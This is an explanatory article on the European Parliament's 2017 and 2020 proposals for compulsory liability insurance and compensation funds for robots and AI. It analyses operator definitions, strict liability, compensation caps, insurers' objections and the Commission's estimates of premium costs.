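# European Parliament proposals for compulsory AI liability insurance and compensation funds

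## What did Parliament ask for in 2017?

Compulsory liability insurance for artificial intelligence would work like compulsory car insurance. Anyone who makes or runs a machine that can hurt people would have to hold insurance that compensates those it hurts. The European Parliament has put this idea to the European Commission twice. In February 2017 it asked for a law on robots that would require insurance and set up a fund to compensate victims whom no insurance covers. In October 2020 it sent a complete draft regulation, which kept the insurance requirement for high-risk AI but rejected legal personality for machines and a publicly financed EU fund. Neither request became law. The Commission proposed rules on AI damage in the AI Liability Directive of 2022 but left insurance to a later review, and it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

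With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets Parliament request a proposal. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) described the 2017 resolution as a formal request under this article. The Commission may refuse but must give its reasons (EU Reporter, *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU-wide liability rules*, 2017).

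### Who pays when a robot hurts someone

Suppose a delivery robot turns sharply on a pavement and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks her wrist. She may have up to three ways to claim compensation, which differ in what she has to prove.

Under fault-based liability, a person injured by a robot must show that somebody acted wrongly or carelessly, for example that the delivery company skipped the brake checks. If everyone did their job properly, the victim gets nothing. Under strict liability, whoever controls the risk pays, even if they were not at fault, and the victim must prove only the injury and that the robot caused it. Under product liability, the victim claims against the producer and must prove a defect in the robot, the damage, and the link between the two, but not carelessness. Product liability has had a common EU basis since Directive 85/374/EEC of 1985, while fault-based and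 strict liability remain largely matters of national law.

None of this helps her if the person who owes her money can't pay. The same problem arose with cars long before robots, and European countries solved it in two steps. First, car owners must buy insurance that covers what the driver owes to other people, so an injured person can collect from the insurer even if the driver has no money. Second, each country has a guarantee fund for victims of drivers who are uninsured or flee the scene. Insurers typically finance the fund, which pays roughly what an insurer would have paid.

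A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, though. A duty to insure therefore ensures that there is money but does not settle who was responsible, and members hoped that the insurance proposed in the 2017 resolution would help with both.

### Why members thought existing law would fail

The request began with a working group that Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up in 2015, according to the European Parliament study *European civil law rules in robotics*. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg Social Democrat, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it to a vote. She presented her *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) on 31 May 2016. The full Parliament adopted an amended version on 16 February 2017 as the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

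In recitals AB to AI, the reasons given before the demands, members argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the less sense it makes to treat it as a simple tool in somebody's hands. They accepted that existing rules work where a victim can trace the robot's act to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it. But if a robot makes its own decisions, those rules would no longer identify who has to pay. Members did not think product liability would fill the gap, since in their reading the 1985 directive covers only manufacturing defects and requires the victim to prove them. Robots that learn from their own experience add to the problem because their behaviour is to some degree unpredictable.

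The pedestrian's case shows what they had in mind. After six months on the street, the robot might have taught itself to cut corners, even though the company maintained it properly and the software learned as its designers intended. The pedestrian would struggle to show that anyone was careless, and the producer would reply that the robot had no defect when it left the factory.

This argument is strong against relying on fault alone, but weaker against strict liability and product liability. Members noted in recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and strict liability applies even if nobody foresaw the harm. The recital on product liability also understates the scope of the 1985 directive, which tests whether a product is as safe as people may expect and so covers bad designs as well as manufacturing defects. The remaining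 problems are proving the claim and identifying the right defendant among the makers, programmers, owners and users, which are serious for an injured person but fall short of a legal vacuum.

Some members of Parliament were not persuaded, or at least not yet. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), the first batch of the committee's amendments, includes a recital from three centre-right members, Therese Comodini Cachia, Michał Boni and Tadeusz Zwiefka. It records the view of robotics researchers and innovators that it "might be too early" for a liability framework, and that one could hinder innovation. The adopted text does not include this recital. Parltrack, a site that archives Parliament's files, also lists separate roll calls on recitals AB, AC, AD and AF at the final vote. Members usually ask for a separate vote on a passage when some of them want it removed.

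### Insurance, a fund and the robot's own account

In paragraph 57 members called obligatory insurance "a possible solution to the complexity of allocating responsibility", as with cars. But they noted that car insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas a scheme for robots should take into account "all potential responsibilities in the chain". Most naturally read, this means a policy that covers harm caused by the robot, whichever of the people behind it is responsible. The pedestrian would collect first, and the insurer would then argue with the maker, the programmer and the owner about who bears the cost. Such a policy would avoid the problem that liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, but Parliament did not spell it out. Paragraph 58 adds a fund, also based on the car model, for cases where no insurance cover exists, and calls on insurers to develop suitable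 products.

The plan covered only robots, although it later became known as an "AI insurance" proposal. Parliament's working definition of a smart robot included "at least a minor physical support", so a credit-scoring program on a server would have fallen outside it. Members wanted compulsory insurance for robots only "where relevant and necessary for specific categories", which they did not name.

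In paragraph 59, members asked the Commission to examine a list of options when it assessed the impact of a future law.

Parliament's wording was that "producers, or owners" of robots would buy the insurance. There are reasons for choosing either. A producer knows the machine and can include the premium in its price, while an owner knows where and how hard the robot works, which may matter more for the risk.

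Members also suggested that a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user could have limited liability in return for paying into a compensation fund or joining with others to buy insurance. Victims would then have a guaranteed source of compensation. Under paragraph 52, however, except in cases of damage to property, the law should not restrict the type or extent of damages "on the sole grounds" that a non-human agent caused the harm. The limit would therefore presumably apply to the pedestrian's crushed bicycle but not to her wrist. The words "on the sole grounds" leave room for argument, since a lawyer could say that the limit is based on the contribution to the fund and not on the fact that a robot caused the harm.

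Parliament also left open how to finance the fund. A single general fund for all smart autonomous robots would be large enough to absorb a year of high claims, but makers of robot lawnmowers would help pay for accidents involving surgical robots. A separate fund for each category would match contributions to risks more closely, but some funds might be so small that a single large claim could empty them. A one-off fee when the robot goes on the market would be easy to collect, but someone would have to estimate the robot's accident costs over its whole working life. Periodic payments could be adjusted to the claims record, but someone would have to keep track of each robot as it changes hands.

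That is one use for the public register in option (e). Each robot would have a registration number, and anyone dealing with the robot could look up its fund, the limits on liability for property damage, and the names and functions of the contributors. The pedestrian could use the number to find out where to send her claim.

Option (f), the famous one, was that "in the long run" the law might give at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. The closest familiar comparison is a limited company, which can owe money in its own name and whose creditors can normally claim only its own assets. An electronic person would owe the pedestrian her damages and would presumably pay them out of its fund. Humans would still have to put the money in, but she would not need to find out which of them was responsible,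 and their own liability might be limited to the fund. Members did not want this soon, and held in paragraph 56 that, at least at the present stage, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

### The missing half of a sentence

Option (b) in the adopted text is incomplete. It asks the Commission to consider ensuring that a compensation fund "would not only serve the purpose of guaranteeing compensation" where insurance does not cover the damage, but it has no "but also" clause stating what other purpose the fund would serve. The summary in the Legislative Observatory, Parliament's public database of procedures, repeats the incomplete wording.

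The other half is in the draft that Delvaux presented in May 2016. Compensation was to remain the fund's primary goal, but the fund would also serve for "financial operations in the interests of the robot", such as making investments, receiving gifts and collecting what people paid robots for their work. It would therefore also have been the robot's bank account. Somebody apparently cut the second half before the vote and left the first half incomplete.

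With the lost words restored, the options fit together much better. A robot with its own money, a registration number, a ceiling on property claims and a legal status of its own is something very like a small company. Members removed or softened several parts of that design before they adopted the text:

| Point | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict liability as the rule | The Commission is to choose between strict liability and "risk management" after an in-depth evaluation |
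| Ceiling on liability | Property claims only up to the amount in the fund; no ceiling for other harm | Limited liability for those who contribute or insure jointly, with no details |
| Effect of greater robot autonomy | Less responsibility for other parties | More responsibility for the robot's trainer |
| Electronic persons | "Specific rights and obligations" | A duty to make good damage, "in the long run"; no mention of rights |

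The "risk management" approach in the first row places liability on the person best able to minimise a risk and deal with its effects, instead of on the person who was negligent. The third row shows the most telling change. In the draft, human responsibility shrank as robots became more autonomous, so the robot itself would have been liable for a growing share of the damage, which was a reason to create electronic personality. The adopted paragraph reverses this, and because humans are also responsible for more autonomous robots, there is much less need for an electronic person.

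### Could, explore, should

The resolution varies in how firmly it calls for compulsory insurance. Paragraphs 57 and 58 suggest that insurance "could be" a solution and that a fund "could" supplement it. Paragraph 59 presents it as an option for the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider". But the annex, which contains Parliament's recommendations for the content of the law, states that an obligatory insurance scheme "should be established", possibly through a duty on producers to insure, and that a fund should supplement it.

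These passages can be reconciled if paragraph 59 covers only the impact assessment, which should consider every option. The formal request, in paragraph 65, is for a directive (an EU law that each member state turns into its own national law) following the recommendations in the annex. On that reading, Parliament asked for insurance and a fund, as the annex recommends. But the history of the text suggests that the passages may differ because members revised some and not others. They qualified the insurance passages in the body of the resolution, adding the words about specific categories and about the whole chain of responsibility, and they rewrote the annex on strict liability. They left the annex on insurance alone, so the two sentences there are word for word those of the 2016 draft. It is hard to tell whether they did so deliberately.

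Parliament's press office presented this as a firm request, but only for self-driving cars. According to its release of 16 February, in Estonian *Saadikud soovivad uusi robootikat käsitlevaid õigusnorme* (2017), members called for compulsory insurance and an additional fund for victims of accidents with these cars.

### The vote and the Commission's answer

Parliament's own publications give different results for the vote. The Legislative Observatory's summary, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. The press release gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. Insurance Journal (2017) and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* give the same figures as the press release, but may have taken them from it. The best source for the exact figure is the roll call, number 56 in the day's official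 minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), in Polish. The request passed on either count, because both exceed the majority of all members that an Article 225 request needs, which was then 376 of 751.

Delvaux was still unhappy, though not about insurance. Her draft had asked for serious consideration of a general basic income, but the majority removed that request. Insurance Journal reported her complaint that her colleagues had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market".

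Early signs suggested that the Commission saw less of a gap in the law than Parliament did. In the plenary debate on the eve of the vote, a speaker apparently answering for the Commission pointed out that EU legislation on robots already existed, including the Machinery Directive and the General Product Safety Directive, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. The Commission replied formally on 16 May 2017, in a document Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310. National Law Review summarised the reply as a series of initiatives on product safety and producers' liability law, research funding, and certification and insurance schemes for self-driving cars. That summary mentions neither a general duty to insure robots nor a compensation fund, and it connects insurance only with cars, which owners already had to insure.

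## What would the 2020 draft regulation have required?

In 2020 Parliament asked again, and this time it drafted the law itself. The rapporteur was Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). According to the EPP Group's *Strict liability rules for high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems* (2020), he presented his draft to the Legal Affairs Committee on 12 May, using self-driving cars and parcel drones as examples.

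The full Parliament adopted an amended version on 20 October 2020 as a resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), with a draft regulation of 15 articles attached. The vote was 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the summary in Parliament's Legislative Observatory. The margin was far wider than in 2017.

Members now wanted a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, instead of a directive. The new text covered software without a physical body, so a credit-scoring program counted as an AI system. Members dropped the idea of electronic persons, writing in paragraph 7 that it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", since the harm is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. In his draft report, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, Voss (2020) had dismissed any discussion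 of the idea as "obsolete".

### Two kinds of operator

The draft regulation would have made the operator liable, and a system could have both a frontend and a backend operator. Article 3 defines the frontend operator as any person or company that has a degree of control over a risk of running the system and benefits from its operation. The backend operator continuously defines the features of the technology and provides data and an essential support service, so it also has some control over the risk. In the example of the pedestrian and the delivery robot, the delivery company is the frontend operator. A software company that steers the robot from a data centre and sends it updates is probably the backend operator.

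The law professor Christiane Wendehorst writes in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that she devised the division between frontend and backend operators, which first appeared in a 2019 report by a Commission expert group. Voss's draft had covered only the "deployer", roughly the frontend operator, and would have treated the backend operator like a producer. Members had a good reason to go further because, as they noted in recital 10, the more autonomous a system is, the more depends on whoever shapes its algorithms. A frontend operator such as the delivery company may do little more than choose the route.

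The draft does not clearly separate operator liability from product liability, however. A backend operator counts as an "operator" only if the 1985 product liability directive does not already cover its liability, and under Article 11 the directive applies to a backend operator that is also the producer. A robot maker that runs its own updates might therefore avoid the draft's strict liability, and the pedestrian would have to prove a defect to get compensation from it. Zech (2022), in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, also found that the draft did not conclusively settle manufacturers' responsibility. *AI and Civil Liability*, an article from the AI-Regulation Chair, a research group, raises a smaller problem with the definition. A backend operator must both define the technology and provide data, so a company that buys its data from a broker might not qualify.

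### Strict liability and the blank annex

Article 4 would have made the operators of a high-risk system strictly liable for any harm it caused. They could not have avoided liability by showing that they took every care or that the system acted on its own. Their only defence would have been force majeure, an outside event that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, such as an earthquake that throws the robot into the crowd. Article 10 would have reduced compensation for a victim who was partly to blame and ruled it out for one who was solely to blame. The pedestrian would have benefited from strict liability only if delivery robots were on the list of high-risk systems.

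The draft treats a system as high-risk if it operates autonomously and has a significant potential to cause harm in a way that is "random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Recital 13 contrasts strangers on a public square with a patient who has agreed to an operation. A surgical robot might therefore not qualify as high-risk, even if it could injure someone badly.

The draft required an annex listing every high-risk system. Voss had proposed five entries:

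- drones
- vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5, which can drive themselves without a human ready to take over
- autonomous traffic management systems
- autonomous robots
- autonomous cleaning devices for public places

These entries are very uneven. "Autonomous robots" could include almost any machine that moves by itself, including the cleaning devices that have their own entry. Parliament adopted the annex blank. According to Wendehorst, the list had met heavy resistance because of its inconsistencies, and members may have found it too hard to agree on a better one. It also seemed convenient to wait for the list in the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, which the Commission was then preparing.

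Because the list was blank, nobody could tell from the text who had to insure. The Commission could have filled it in when it made its own proposal. Once the law was in force, the Commission would have reviewed the list at least every six months and could have changed it by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

Wendehorst argues that copying the AI Act's list would not have solved the problem. The stand-alone systems on the list the Commission proposed in 2021, such as recruitment software, mainly threaten fundamental rights. The proposal did not directly cover cars or aircraft, although drones and self-driving vehicles were the first two entries on Voss's list. More fundamentally, a product may need strict safety rules and still be harmless unless it has a defect, in which case product liability is enough. Strict liability makes sense for things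 that do serious or frequent harm even when nobody has made a mistake. Wendehorst would consider it for large cleaning robots in public spaces but not for small vacuum cleaners. A study that Parliament published in July 2025 nevertheless recommended strict liability for high-risk systems as the AI Act defines them, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*.

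Members also worried about dangerous systems that the Commission had not yet assessed. Under paragraph 21 of the resolution, such a system would be subject to strict liability if it caused "repeated incidents resulting in serious harm ...". If the Commission later added the system to the high-risk list, the listing would apply retroactively from the first proven incident. *AI and Civil Liability* points out that the resolution doesn't specify who would decide whether a system met this test or whether two incidents would be enough, and that the draft regulation itself omits the rule. The rule would also have made operators strictly liable for accidents that happened before they were required to insure.

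### What each operator had to insure

Under Article 4(4), the frontend operator must have liability insurance for the operation of the system, and the backend operator must cover its services with business liability or product liability insurance. Both policies must be adequate for the compensation that the regulation provides.

A single delivery robot would therefore need at least two policies. In 2017, members had seemed to want one policy that would pay out no matter who in the chain was responsible. Article 4(4) ties insurance to the responsible parties, but recital 22 keeps some of the 2017 idea by calling for an investigation into how insurance could be tied to the product instead.

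The draft also does not make clear which backend operators must insure. Article 4(4) refers to "the backend operator", and the definition of that term has no exception for producers. Read literally, the article requires insurance even from a company that is exempt from strict liability because product liability law applies to it. The article's mention of product liability insurance supports this reading, but such a company would be buying cover for amounts it could never owe under the regulation.

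Operators, such as the owner of a self-driving car, would not need a second policy if their motor insurance or another compulsory policy already covered the required amounts. Members amended Voss's draft to also count "existing voluntary corporate insurance funds", but did not define the term. If it includes money that a company sets aside for claims against it, a large operator could comply without any outside insurer. Its victims would then depend on the company staying solvent, which is the risk that compulsory insurance is supposed to remove.

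### What the caps mean for victims

Article 5 limits compensation to EUR 2 million for death or injury and EUR 1 million for property damage or significant immaterial harm, meaning non-physical harm that causes a verifiable economic loss. Voss had proposed EUR 10 million for death or injury and EUR 2 million for property. Agence Europe reported the lower figures before the committee's version reached the full Parliament. Insurance had to match only the caps, so lowering them reduced the required coverage as well as the maximum compensation.

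If several victims together claim more than the cap, Article 5(2) reduces every payment by the same proportion:

payment = claim × (cap ÷ total of all claims)

Suppose one operation of a high-risk system injures three people, with losses of EUR 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8 million. Their claims total EUR 4 million and the cap is EUR 2 million, so each person receives half of what they claimed.

| EUR million | Claim | Voss's draft | Adopted text, shared cap | Adopted text, cap per person |
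|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Victim B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Victim C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

An operator with a EUR 2 million policy would have complied with the law, and the victims of a EUR 4 million loss would have borne the other EUR 2 million unless they had a claim on another basis.

The last column is there because the adopted text is inconsistent about whether the cap applies to each victim or to all victims together. Voss's cap was clearly a total for "one or several persons" harmed by the same operation. Members changed Article 5(1) to refer to "an affected person", and in recital 16 they justified the low ceiling on the ground that it applies to the harm of a single person. That suggests EUR 2 million for each victim. But they kept Article 5(2), which treats the same figures as "maximum total amounts" for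 everybody. The shared cap is probably the better reading, because the pro rata rule would otherwise have almost no effect. An insurer would still want to be certain, since a cap per person doesn't limit the total cost of one accident.

Article 6(2) has another slip, which was already in Voss's draft. It limits compensation for injured survivors to the amount in Article 5(1)(b), the lower cap for property damage. Presumably the drafters meant Article 5(1)(a).

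*AI and Civil Liability* also criticises the caps because they could leave some victims of high-risk systems worse off than victims of ordinary ones. The draft sets no cap for other AI and leaves compensation to national law. In a country with generous rules, such as France or Belgium, someone hurt by an ordinary system could therefore recover losses that a victim of a high-risk system could not, and the operator of the more dangerous system would face less financial risk in that respect. This matters most for catastrophic injuries. A pedestrian with a broken wrist would have losses far below the cap and would benefit from not having to prove fault. She might still receive nothing for pain and suffering, because Article 6 lists medical costs, lost earnings and increased needs but does not mention it. *AI and Civil Liability* expresses only the hope that courts would treat such suffering as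 part of the injury.

Wendehorst thinks the draft goes too far by including immaterial harm, which Voss had left out. If recruitment software advised an employer against a candidate, who then lost the income from the job, the operator would owe compensation under strict liability even if the advice was sound and nobody had discriminated. She considers the possible claims endless and difficult to insure. Members also had doubts, and asked the Commission to examine whether including such harm was necessary.

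### Who pays in the end

Article 11 makes all operators of a system jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the full amount from any one of them. If the pedestrian loses EUR 20,000, she can claim all of that from the delivery company, whose insurer pays, without first working out whether the company or its software supplier was more to blame.

Once she has received all the compensation the regulation entitles her to, the delivery company can recover part of the money from the software company under Article 12. Their shares depend on how much control each had over the risk. If the software company had 70 percent of the control, it owes EUR 14,000. If the software company is bankrupt, the delivery company bears that share too. Voss's draft had split the cost equally unless there was a reason not to, which is simpler but less fair when one party makes nearly all the decisions.

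An insurer that has paid takes over the victim's claims against anyone else for the same damage, up to the amount it paid. It could therefore sue the robot's manufacturer, although it would have to prove a defect. This is probably the draft's most useful feature for victims, because companies that can afford experts handle the technical dispute after the victims have been paid.

### AI outside the list

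Most AI would have fallen under Article 8, which kept fault-based liability but reversed the burden of proof, so operators would have been liable unless they proved they were not at fault. An operator could do this by showing that the system started without their knowledge despite all reasonable precautions, or that they used due diligence in choosing a suitable system, putting it into operation properly, monitoring it and installing every available update. If a hacker caused the harm and was untraceable or had no money, the operator would still have had to pay.

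The draft imposes no duty to insure here. Wendehorst objects that the rule applies to consumers as well as businesses, so the owner of a smart lawnmower could face a liability that national law would hardly ever impose. It seems that the owner would have to prove that all updates were installed even if a missing update could not have caused the accident. Members softened the rule somewhat by writing in recital 18 that the duties of care should take account of whether an operator is a consumer or a professional, but the owner would still face presumed fault without the draft's cap and possibly without insurance.

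### Public money and national funds

In paragraph 25, members rejected a compensation mechanism "at Union level, funded with public money" as a way to fill gaps in insurance. Voss had argued that such schemes would burden taxpayers for no good reason and that people were using hypothetical scenarios to lobby for them. He was confident that insurers would develop whatever cover was needed. His colleagues were less sure. They replaced his appeal to the market with a warning that relying on it entirely for compulsory insurance would probably lead to uniform policies and disproportionately high premiums. They wanted the Commission to work with insurers on affordable cover.

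Paragraph 25 rejects compensation funds paid for with public money. Under the 2017 options, manufacturers, owners and others would have paid into the fund, so it did not need public money. Paragraph 25 does not rule out a fund of that kind, but the 2020 draft regulation does not include one.

Recital 22 of the draft does encourage member states to set up a special fund for a limited time when compensation significantly exceeds the caps, for example after an accident with many victims. Voss had compared this to the funds that governments create after large terrorist attacks. Members added that such funds could also pay for harm from a system that is not yet on the high-risk list and therefore not yet insured. But recitals are not binding, so no government would have had to create a fund, and members did not specify who would finance one. The three victims who are EUR 2 million short could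 not rely on such a fund, since it is unclear whether three injured people would qualify as an exceptional case.

### If the operator has no insurance

The draft regulation requires insurance but hardly deals with operators who fail to buy it. None of its 15 articles sets a penalty, requires member states to set one, or names an authority to check that operators have cover. National governments might have added such rules, with different results in each country.

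The 2020 draft does not give the victim a direct claim against the insurer. The EU's motor insurance directive, which members cited as their model, lets an injured person claim directly from the driver's insurer. Under the draft, the pedestrian's claim is against the operator, and national law would determine whether she could claim directly from the insurer if the operator refused to pay or went bankrupt. The draft also has no rule on whether an insurer could refuse her claim because the operator had broken a condition of the policy, for example by skipping an update.

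The national funds in recital 22 are for mass accidents and for systems not yet on the list. Unlike the guarantee funds for cars, they would not compensate someone hurt by a listed system whose operator had not bought the required insurance. If that operator had no money and there was no other operator or producer to claim from, a victim who won in court could receive nothing.

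## Could AI liability be insured, and what would compulsory cover cost?

A company that cannot pay for an accident also has less reason to prevent one. Suppose the delivery company owns EUR 200,000 and faces a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that causes EUR 2 million of harm. The average harm is EUR 20,000 a year, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its average loss is only EUR 2,000. Better sensors would halve the risk and cost EUR 5,000 a year. They would prevent an average of EUR 10,000 of harm a year but save the company only EUR 1,000, so it has no financial reason to buy them.

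In *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, the legal scholars Faure and Li (2022) give this as the main economic argument for compulsory liability insurance. A company in this position will not choose to buy enough insurance, because most of the premium would protect other people's money. If the law requires a EUR 2 million policy, the company has to pay for the whole risk. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium equals the probability of the accident times the damage, or EUR 20,000. If the insurer charges half as much for robots with the better sensors, the company can spend EUR 5,000 on sensors to save EUR 10,000 on the premium. This works only if the insurer can tell which robots have the sensors.

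### Which operators should have to insure

The argument applies only where the harm could exceed what the operator owns. Faure and Li therefore criticise the 2020 draft regulation for requiring insurance for every high-risk system. They give the example of a restaurant robot that drops its plates. The owner can pay for a guest's ruined dress, but may go bankrupt if several guests are burned. They see no reason to assume that recruitment software, though high-risk under the proposed AI Act, could bankrupt anyone. But that depends on which harms the law covers. Wendehorst's worry about endless claims for lost income suggests that recruitment software could create large liabilities too.

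*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), by the Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, had proposed a similar test. It considered compulsory insurance more suitable as the potential harm grows more frequent or severe, and as the operator becomes less likely to be able to pay. Members of Parliament kept the frequency and severity of harm as criteria but dropped the operator's ability to pay.

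Many companies buy liability insurance without being legally required to. About 80 percent of manufacturers hold it, according to a study cited in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), the staff document that compared options for the AI Liability Directive. The figure for AI operators may differ. Compulsory insurance would mainly affect uninsured companies, and the argument above suggests that these include those least able to pay.

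### Too little data, too many kinds of machine

Insurance Europe, the federation of European insurers' associations, objected on the day of the 2017 vote. Its representative Nicolas Jeanmart argued that compulsory insurance needs enough claims data, a high level of standardisation and plenty of insurance capacity, and that robotics had none of these (EUbusiness, *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report*, 2017). Insurers would have to charge extra for the uncertainty, he said, and the cost might keep new products off the market.

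Insurance Europe made the same case against compulsory cover in its comments on the AI Liability Directive, and later asked the Commission to withdraw the directive (Insurance Europe, 2024). The industry's interests are mixed, because a duty to insure would bring insurers new customers but also limit their freedom to refuse risks and write exclusions, which the federation defends as contractual freedom.

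Faure and Li, who do not speak for the industry, share the concern about data. An insurer that cannot estimate a risk adds a surcharge or declines to cover it. They also say the law is unclear about who is liable for harm caused by AI and how a victim can prove what caused it. Strict liability would remove some of this uncertainty, since the insurer would know that its customer must pay. Clear caps on liability would also help, but those in the 2020 draft were ambiguous.

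The Commission replied that the shortage of data would pass. AI systems generate data as they run, the AI Act would require documentation, and another proposed law, the Data Act, would improve access to both. This is plausible for a robot that stays much the same for years, but after a major software update, last year's accident record no longer describes the current robot. A faulty update can also affect every robot that receives it in the same week. Car crashes, by contrast, are mostly independent of one another, which lets insurers spread the cost across many customers.

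AI's variety is a separate difficulty. Insurance Europe argued that strict liability with compulsory insurance works only when the risks are sufficiently similar, and AI covers a very wide range of devices and uses. Jeanmart's statement called the 2017 plan a "blanket" scheme, but members had asked for insurance only for specific categories of robot, so lawnmowers and surgical robots would not need to share a pool. But narrow categories can make pools too small for insurers to predict next year's claims, as a pool of forty cleaning robots would be.

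The comparison with cars is also weak because motor insurance covers the use of a car. If robot producers bought the insurance instead, as the 2017 resolution suggested they might, an injured pedestrian could still have to prove a defect. Self-driving cars are the exception. Faure and Li point out that existing motor insurance law already applies to them in most countries, so an injured person can claim from the car's insurer, which can then pursue the software developer.

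### Careless customers and reluctant insurers

Insurance Europe also warned that operators with compulsory cover would do too little to prevent accidents because they would expect the insurer to pay. This problem, known as moral hazard, is real, but it also affects voluntary insurance, which the federation supports. Insurers deal with it by raising the premium after a claim, setting safety conditions, or making the customer bear the first part of each loss.

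With compulsory cover, these tools must not reduce what the victim receives. Suppose the delivery company has agreed to bear the first EUR 5,000 of any claim and then goes bankrupt. If the insurer may deduct that amount, the pedestrian who lost EUR 20,000 receives only EUR 15,000. A better rule is for the insurer to pay her in full and reclaim the EUR 5,000 from its customer. Motor insurance law similarly stops insurers from using a breach of the policy against the victim. An insurer that must pay in full bears the risk that its customer cannot repay it, and will charge for that risk.

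Insurers may also struggle to see how careful a customer is. The owner of a delivery robot can show maintenance records, but a producer makes many of its most important safety decisions during design, often before it buys a policy. Faure and Li note that information about a customer's behaviour can be very expensive to obtain in digital markets. Without that information, insurers charge careful and careless companies the same premium, which removes the incentive in the sensor example.

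If a company may not operate without insurance, insurers decide which machines can be used in public. Faure and Li warn that a strict duty to insure would make insurers "de facto licensors of AI". Insurers' refusals could keep dangerous robots off the pavement, but they may also refuse machines they do not understand, or whose market is too small to be worth studying.

Faure and Li propose requiring operators to prove that they can pay, through means such as a bank guarantee, a bond or their own reserves. International conventions on nuclear liability accept insurance or other financial security, and EU rules on storing carbon dioxide underground are similarly broad. The 2020 draft moved slightly in this direction by mentioning "corporate insurance funds", which it did not define.

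### Finding the operators, and the ones rich enough to pay

Authorities can check whether cars are insured by consulting the vehicle register. Insurance Europe pointed out that no such source exists for AI operators, who work in many different industries. This seems solvable for physical machines. MEPs had proposed a register of robots in 2017, and the Commission considered a rule presuming that the operator is the business in whose name the product is registered. Software is harder to track because a company can start using a new program without anyone outside noticing.

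Requiring fewer people to insure would also help. Faure and Li think separate policies for frontend and backend operators add needless cost, so they would place the duty on one party that controls the activity.

Some producers are so large that insurance adds little. Faure and Li note that BP had no insurance for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill but paid enormous damages from its own resources. A typical driver could not do this, which is another difference between cars and AI. A large robot maker could reasonably ask for an exemption, but somebody would have to check every year that it still had the money. The exemption would not help robotics start-ups, which the Commission thought could face a substantial risk of insolvency.

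### When a pool or a fund works better

Where insurers know too little about a risk, the operators may know enough to cover one another. Shipowners do this through Protection and Indemnity Clubs, mutual associations that cover claims against their members, including for oil pollution. Because members share the cost of claims, they have a reason to monitor each other. The club can also ask them for further contributions after a bad year, so it does not need to set premiums exactly right in advance. Faure and Li suggest that hospitals could similarly share the risk of AI that helps doctors make diagnoses.

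A pool of this kind suits a fairly small number of solvent operators with the same unusual technology. It would suit delivery robots less well if most of their operators were start-ups, because several might fail just when the pool needed their money. Competitors may also be unwilling to share their accident records.

A compensation fund would cover cases that neither insurance nor a pool covers. The 2019 expert group recommended funds for victims who are entitled to compensation but cannot collect it, for example because the operator is bankrupt and uninsured. Faure and Li would also consider a fund for harm that AI has clearly caused when nobody can tell which system was responsible. If two companies' robots pass on a dark street and one knocks down a pedestrian, she may be unable to prove a claim against either company, and no liability insurer would have to pay.

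Insurance Europe objected in 2017 that funds create moral hazard too, since taxpayers or the whole industry pay for one producer's accident. This is a good argument against replacing insurance with a fund, but a weaker one against a fund that only covers losses that insurance doesn't, particularly if the fund can recover its money from the operator who failed to insure.

### The Commission's price for the duty

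The European Commission estimated how much insurance premiums would rise under a package that made it easier for victims to prove their claims and held professional operators of certain highly autonomous systems strictly liable. Premiums would rise by 25 percent (EUR 8.89 million to EUR 26.84 million a year) without a duty to insure, and by 35 percent (EUR 12.44 million to EUR 37.57 million) with one. The duty would therefore add about EUR 3.6 million to EUR 10.7 million a year across the EU.

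In the main text, the Commission describes these as increases in the EU's overall liability premiums. That cannot be right, because 35 percent of the EUR 42 billion that Europeans paid for general liability insurance in 2019 would be EUR 14.7 billion. Annex 10 shows that the percentages apply to a tiny part of this sum:

| EUR million | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums linked to AI, based on AI's share of the EU economy in 2020 | 10.67 | 32.21 |
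| Doubled, because insurers lack data | 21.34 | 64.42 |
| One third of that, where the reform would make a difference | 7.11 | 21.47 |
| Multiplied by five, to allow for growth up to 2025 | about 36 | about 107 |
| Increase with easier proof and strict liability (25%) | 8.89 | 26.84 |
| Increase with a duty to insure as well (35%) | 12.44 | 37.57 |

In the first step, the Commission divided the size of the AI market (EUR 3.5 billion to EUR 10.7 billion) by the size of the economy (EUR 14 trillion). It reported the results as 0.002 and 0.007 percent, but they are about 0.025 and 0.077 percent. The error does not affect the totals, because the amounts in euros are roughly right.

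The 25 and 35 percent figures are assumptions. The Commission gave reasons for them, mainly that insurers would lose some of their freedom to exclude or limit risks, but did not derive them from claims data or insurers' quotations. The calculation therefore assumes that the duty to insure adds ten percentage points and cannot confirm it.

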